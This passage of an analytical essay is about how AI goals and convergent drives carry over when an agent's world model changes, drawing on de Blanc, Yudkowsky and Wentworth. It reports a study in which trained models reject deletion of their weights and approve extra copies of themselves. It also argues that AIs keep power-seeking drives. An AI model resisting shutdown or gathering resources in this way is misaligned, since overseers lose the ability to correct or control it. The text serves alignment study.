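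Other scenarios resembled the example of the sign. Hao and Ho asked each model whether an identical deployment, meaning a separately running system with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, was itself. They also asked whether it would approve a plan to shut it down, delete its weights and give its work to another deployment.

| The model learned that it is | Says an identical deployment is itself | Approves replacement by an identical deployment | Approves replacement by an unrelated one |
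|---|---|---|---|
| No training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The models that identified with their weights had become more likely to reject deletion, but they usually approved it when the same weights would continue elsewhere. Hao and Ho connect this to Parfit's claim that identity isn't what matters in survival. The models that identified with a running process responded like the man who regards division as death, though this was consistent with their training, which had taught them that another process with the same content was a different individual.

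Hao and Ho proposed an extra copy of each model's own deployment that would not help with its task. The untrained models approved the copy 15% of the time, while the four kinds that identified with something other than a running process approved it 42% to 53% of the time.

The models only chose between written options and could not act on their choices. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. The comparison with untrained models is also uncertain, because one of the five rarely answered questions about itself and reached a decision in only 9 of its 64 responses about deleting its weights. But the pattern was similar across the models, and the training had described only what the model was.

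Hao and Ho also examined the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's defines the assistant as the participant the user interacts with, without specifying what "I" refers to. Anthropic's describes its model Claude as a character that the underlying network produces, but leaves open how the character and the network are related. Hao and Ho argue that a model will form some account of itself in training even if its developers don't choose one.

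## Do convergent drives carry over to a new world model better than rich goals?

In the logged house and split shutdown state examples, POWER kept its old ranking only after someone translated the old goals. Whether convergent drives carry over therefore depends partly on how well goals can be translated. De Blanc's corridor example is small enough to trace both a goal and a drive through the same change.

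### Matching states by simulation

De Blanc translates a goal with a map, φ, which assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. If φ gives a new state an even chance of being an old state worth 1 or one worth 0, the new state is worth 1/2.

He wants φ to depend on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match the states one to one, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to a one-to-one match. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

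To find φ, he also looks for a map back, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it may not exactly undo φ. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call *bisimulation*. The agent can predict the effect of a move in the new corridor by translating its location into the old model, making the move there and translating the result back. The closer this comes to the new model's prediction, the better the maps. The same test applies in the other direction and to sensor readings.

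De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If P is a model's own prediction and Q is the prediction by way of the other model, the divergence in bits is

D(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero if the predictions agree and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. The best maps are the ones that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

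Here T is the table of movements for an action x, A is the table of readings, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. For whole tables, D adds up the divergences for all starting states. (De Blanc prints an extra map in each of the terms for readings, but those tables can't be multiplied together, and his explanation in words leaves it out.)

His program searches by *hill-climbing*. It starts from random maps, makes small changes and keeps the ones that lower the total. Such a search can get stuck at maps that no small change improves, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result:

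| Location in the new corridor | Match in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (centre) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The map back sends the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one. It sends the old location 3 to the new location 4 with a probability of 0.715 and to the centre with a probability of 0.283. If the agent is in location 2 of the new corridor and moves right, it reaches the centre. The old model instead predicts a move from location 2 to location 3, which the map back translates as "probably location 4". This prediction gives the true result a probability of only 0.283, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits. No pair of maps can remove all such errors, because the old corridor is too short.

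De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, and the old middle locations are recovered about 85% of the time. But the centre of the new corridor, the one location the agent didn't know about, is recovered only 28% of the time.

In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was premature at best. Another asked why de Blanc's method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions it compares. De Blanc doesn't explain the choice, though he does say which prediction should count as the true one in each comparison. He calls the method ad hoc himself and says it would take too much computation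 for large ontologies.

### A goal and a drive in the same corridor

The old goal assigned 1 to the right end and 0 elsewhere. Applying φ gives 1 at the new right end and 0 elsewhere, which de Blanc thought sensible. The result would be less clean for an agent that wanted to be in the old location 2. It would now value location 2 at 1 and the centre at about 1/2, although nothing it used to believe implies that the centre is half as good. An agent that wanted to be anywhere except the ends would keep its goal intact, since all three middle locations would be worth 1.

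De Blanc didn't calculate POWER, so the figures below extend his example. They are based on the assumptions that the agent has an extra action, "stay", and that adding it wouldn't change the map. Without "stay", the agent could rest only at the ends, by walking into the wall. The agent cares only about the long run, and the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Model and goals | Long-run POWER of every location |
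|---|---|
| Four locations | 4/5 |
| Five locations, carried-over rewards | 4/5 |
| Five locations, redrawn rewards | 5/6 |

The agent can settle anywhere, so its POWER is the average of the highest reward in the corridor. After the old rewards are carried over, the centre's reward is a mixture of the two old middle rewards. Locations 2 and 4 already offer those two rewards in full, and no mixture can be higher than the better of them, so the centre never raises the maximum. The drive is therefore unaffected by the most uncertain part of the map.

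If an agent discounts the future, the discovery does change its POWER, as it should. The right end used to be three moves from the left end and is now four. For an agent at the left end with γ = 0.9, the goal of standing at the right end contributes 0.81 to the average that defines POWER in the old corridor and about 0.73 in the new one.

So the goal and the drive both carry over, but they need the map φ to do so. An agent that had lost φ could still calculate a POWER of 5/6 for the new corridor, but its goal would be a table with four entries for five locations. The argument that drives carry over better depends on this difference.

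### What a drive needs from the old model

To calculate its POWER in a new ontology, an agent needs only the new model and a reward distribution, which it can choose afresh. It doesn't need to know how anything in the new ontology relates to the old one. Likewise, it could look for states where its actions make no difference and treat them as death. But before it could look for paperclips, it would have to know what counts as a paperclip in the new ontology.

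Convergent drives may persist even when an agent's goal is translated badly into its new world model. Suppose the translation is so garbled that it in effect assigns random rewards to the new model's states. The agent would no longer do what its designers wanted, but it would still have a goal, and many random goals are easier to achieve with more options open. The exception is an agent whose garbled goal depends only on differences it can't control, such as which of two indistinguishable arrangements of atoms a gas is in. Its actions wouldn't change its expected reward, so it would have no reason to gather resources.

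An AI can keep its convergent drives even when its goal seems hopeless. Suppose Tegmark's soul-saving AI still assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the existence of souls. It can build churches now, which would save 10 souls if souls exist, or gather resources first, which would save 100. If souls don't exist, both plans achieve nothing. Gathering resources has an expected value of 0.1 and building churches 0.01, so the AI should gather resources, however small the probability is. This argument fails if the AI adopts a model in which "soul" has no meaning, because it then has no probability to use in the calculation.

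However, applying an old formula to a new list doesn't always measure the same thing. Suppose four people in one town earn 30,000 each and live alone, while four people in another earn 25,000 each and live as two couples. The first town has the higher average income per person, and the second has the higher average income per household. Both figures are "average income", but someone who had chosen a town by one would have no reason to choose by the other. An agent that has always kept its POWER high, and then draws new rewards for the states of its new model, is in the same position. What it now calls POWER averages over goals it had no reason to consider before, which is how a shutdown state with three coloured lights could end up with higher POWER than a room.

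Drives also need goals because a means is worth only what it leads to. The value of a resource to an agent is the best expected result it can get with the resource minus the best it can get without it. Both terms come from the agent's goal, so if the goal has no value in the new model, neither does the difference. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, makes the related point that one can usually judge a final good by looking at a single event, but the value of a means depends on what comes after it. Adding up means and ends can also count the same value twice. A bus ticket to a concert may be worth as much to someone as the concert, but the two together aren't worth twice as much.

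POWER averages over many goals instead of using the agent's own, but those goals need translating too, because each is a set of numbers for the states of the old model. The carried-over figure of 4/5 came from putting all of them through φ. At most, averaging reduces the effect of translation mistakes. If the agent mistranslates a few goals, POWER changes only a little, whereas an agent that mistranslates its own goal may end up in the wrong place.

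### Acting before the translation is settled

Convergent drives still depend on goals, but they have an advantage because an agent can often tell that a means will be useful before it knows which translation of its goal into the new world model is right.

An agent at the left end of the corridor doesn't yet have to choose between the two answers de Blanc allowed, the right end and the location one step short of it. Under either answer it should move right for the first three moves, and it doesn't have to decide whether to stop until it reaches location 4. If it could use those three moves to think about what its goal meant, it would lose nothing by setting off without an answer. Keeping options open is then useful for the same reason it was useful to Kreps's traveller, except that the traveller was unsure what they would want tomorrow, while the agent is unsure what it wanted all along.

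Whether a drive for power carries over better than a rich goal depends on the possible translations of the goal agreeing that power is useful, and they may not. Suppose a robot has the goal of keeping a wood natural. Its old model didn't distinguish a wood full of native trees from a wood that no machine interferes with, because the robot had never seen one without the other. If "natural" means native trees, the robot has a use for saws, fuel and its own continued operation. If it means free from machines, the best thing the robot can do is leave for good. Until it settles on a translation, it can't tell whether more power over the wood would help it achieve its goal.

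A person who pursues something as a means also behaves differently from one who wants it for its own sake. A stagehand who needs a ladder to hang a lamp will put the ladder back, because someone else will need it to get the show on. If he cared only about hanging the lamp, he could leave the ladder anywhere. Some alignment researchers have suggested building agents that have only instrumental goals of this kind, with no final goal. Such an agent would try to keep widely useful things available to others.

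An ontology change can still cause problems for an agent that pursues only what is widely useful, even though it has no final goal to lose. "Widely useful" refers to what other people are trying to do, so the agent has to recognise their aims in its new model. Unlike a solitary paperclip maker, it can get help from watching what the others around it try to get.

### Rescuing the goal

The argument for drives also assumes that rich goals carry over poorly to a new ontology, and some people deny this. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical species that values warmth in the world for its own sake. Its scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could decide that heat doesn't exist and despair, or it could conclude that heat was the motion of particles all along and go on preferring warm summers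 to cold winters.

Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction as a general rule. If X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes X's place in the agent's values. He argues that physicists discovered that heat isn't basic, not that "there's no such thing as heat." Someone who stops caring about a warm room because of that discovery is also assuming that only basic things can matter, which is not an experimental finding.

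The rule gets harder to apply when the old word covered more than one thing. If the species had lumped together the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chilli pepper, it would have to decide whether both kinds inherit the old value or whether learning the difference should change how it feels about one of them. In other cases, the thing being translated is a theory rather than a feeling. Suppose some members of the species had come to value caloric, the fluid that people once thought heat was made of. They can go back to the feelings about warmth that led them to care about caloric, and start again from there. They shouldn't look for whatever is most like a fluid, such as electricity.

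Yudkowsky doesn't claim that consistency requires any of this. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth altogether is also consistent and will see nothing wrong with their position. His argument is for people who haven't made up their minds. He argues that becoming someone who values nothing isn't a very sensible way for them to clear up their confusion.

That makes the argument less useful for an artificial agent. Someone who loses faith in God can go back to the feelings that faith had organised. If Tegmark's AI has only a formula that counts souls, it has no underlying attitudes to go back to. It can look for the nearest thing to a soul or treat all outcomes as equally good, and the formula gives it no reason to prefer either option. Its programmers could go back to their reasons for writing the formula, but they are different agents. A rich goal that developed out of many attitudes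 and experiences may therefore be easier to carry over to a new world model than a simple one that someone wrote.

### Concepts that a rival model must contain

Rescue would be easier if some concepts were sure to turn up again in any new model. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts. As evidence, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word could refer to. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise. This suggests that convergence is common in our world, but it doesn't show which concepts can be relied on, a question the paper's theorem addresses.

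They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things. Each explains the connection between the two things by a *latent*, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice wants to be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers. She doesn't know what Bob's is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be certain if and only if her latent meets two conditions:

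- *Mediation*: once the latent is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: each observable is enough to determine the latent without the other.

They call a variable that meets both a *natural latent*.

Suppose the observables are two tickets for the same play, each printed with the date and a random serial number. The date is a natural latent because it can be read from either ticket and, once it is known, one ticket gives no information about the other's serial number. Bob's latent has to explain why the two tickets always show the same date, so it must contain the date, though it may contain other things too.

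The converse also holds. Bob can use the whole of the first ticket as his latent, since it accounts for everything the two tickets have in common. So if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, she must be able to read it off the first ticket alone. Bob could also have used the second ticket, so the same holds for that one. A ticket's serial number can't be read off the other ticket, so Alice has no guarantee that Bob's model will contain it.

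Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, then repeats the process. The two majorities almost always match unless the coin is nearly fair. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

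Temperature is another of their examples, which helps de Blanc's agent. In a gas at equilibrium, any fair-sized chunk is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a chunk some distance away. So a new physics that makes the same predictions about those chunks, and explains how they are connected, must contain something that determines temperature. The agent's goal was richer than a count of options, yet this result gives better assurance that the goal will carry over than any result about POWER does.

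The assurance holds only where the old and new models agree about the observables. It covers temperature where classical and quantum physics make the same predictions, but not at very low temperatures, where their predictions differ. It doesn't cover the discovery in the corridor, since the four-location model made wrong predictions. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the observables are independent given the value of something that each of them determines. And even if Alice's concept is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, she may not know which function it is. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

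The theory is also still changing. Wentworth and Lorell first used a looser definition, which doesn't require each observable to determine the latent. In a post presenting *Natural Latents*, they say it put an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything". Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up below a certain temperature and a person gets goose pimples below the same temperature. Temperature can satisfy the looser definition, but each sign shows only whether it is below the threshold, not its exact value. That coarser fact meets the stricter definition.

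*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in 2025 that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one, which meets stricter conditions, also exists with a comparable error. The page now opens with a notice that one step was invalid and that attempts to repair it failed, and it links to a new proof from August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't rely on either proof, but the proofs affect how often we can expect to find latents to which it applies.

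### An agent that never changes its ontology

A more radical objection is that a well-designed agent wouldn't have ontological crises in the first place. Suppose an agent has a prior probability for every world it can conceive of and a goal that assigns a value to each of those worlds. Learning changes the probabilities but not the list of worlds. If the list is long enough, the agent will be able to describe whatever it sees, and if it isn't, the agent will get more and more confused. Its goal remains well defined in both cases.

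An agent can lose the connection between its goal and what its designers meant. Suppose an agent that wants to store phlogiston can think only in terms of phlogiston. When it learns that metals gain weight as they burn, it may decide that phlogiston has negative weight, as some chemists did. Eighteenth-century chemists also called nitrogen "phlogisticated air", so the agent might fill its tanks with nitrogen and believe it had achieved its goal, even though its designers had not got what they wanted.

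De Blanc's own proposal is a partial version of this design. He suggests that the programmer could write a goal for one simple ontology and, before the agent is switched on, have a program translate it into every other ontology the agent might come to believe in. The agent would then start with a complete utility function. But someone still has to do the translating, and the result depends on how good the maps between ontologies are. The method also works only for ontologies the programmer thought to include.

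For an agent of this kind, drives have no advantage over goals. Its list of states and its goal never change, so its concepts of resources and options keep their meaning for the same reason its concept of phlogiston does.

### Which goals fare worst

A goal is most at risk when the old model could express it in only one way and the new model can express it in several. Suppose a robot learned to pick ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse where every ripe tomato was both red and soft. "Pick the red ones", "pick the soft ones" and many mixtures of the two were the same goal there. In a field with a variety that is red while still hard, they become different goals, each a faithful extension of what the robot learned. Some AI safety researchers call this *model splintering*. The new model may be better than the old one in every way, and it can distinguish things the old goal treated as the same because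 it describes more situations and predicts them more accurately.

Splintering comes in degrees. If hard red tomatoes are very rare, the choice between the translations hardly matters. An agent can detect splintering by checking whether the most natural translations of its goal still lead to the same actions. If they don't, it has a good reason to be cautious or to ask someone. It should compare the translations with the original greenhouse, not with the last model it used, because a series of small, reasonable steps can settle on "red" without anyone noticing that "soft" was an alternative.

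Goals about things that leave no separate trace in the agent's observations carry over even less well. Nothing the agent sees depends on the undetectable lamp in the corridor, so a rival model can leave it out. Phlogiston did leave traces, but it was defined by its role in a theory that made wrong predictions, and the new theory explained the same traces by something with a different role. Souls, as Tegmark's AI understands them, may have both problems. These goals aren't especially rich. A count of souls is a much simpler goal than a flourishing garden, but the garden should carry over better because people can recognise it by hundreds of signs, most of which will still be there under any physics.

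Diamonds fall somewhere in between. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* supposes that someone wants an agent to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is made of carbon, and carbon nuclei have six protons, but protons are made of quarks, and quarks may be made of something nobody knows about. That is probably the smaller worry, since any new theory of quarks would have to account for the crystal structure found in every piece of diamond. The larger worry is that someone could know exactly what diamonds are and still not be able to find them in the agent's model of the world.

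Power can also split into two concepts. Until the program with the coloured sign found its copy, what its machine could bring about was the same as what happened because of its goal. If it keeps guarding its own machine after that discovery, it is preserving the wrong one of the two, unless it cared about the machine itself.
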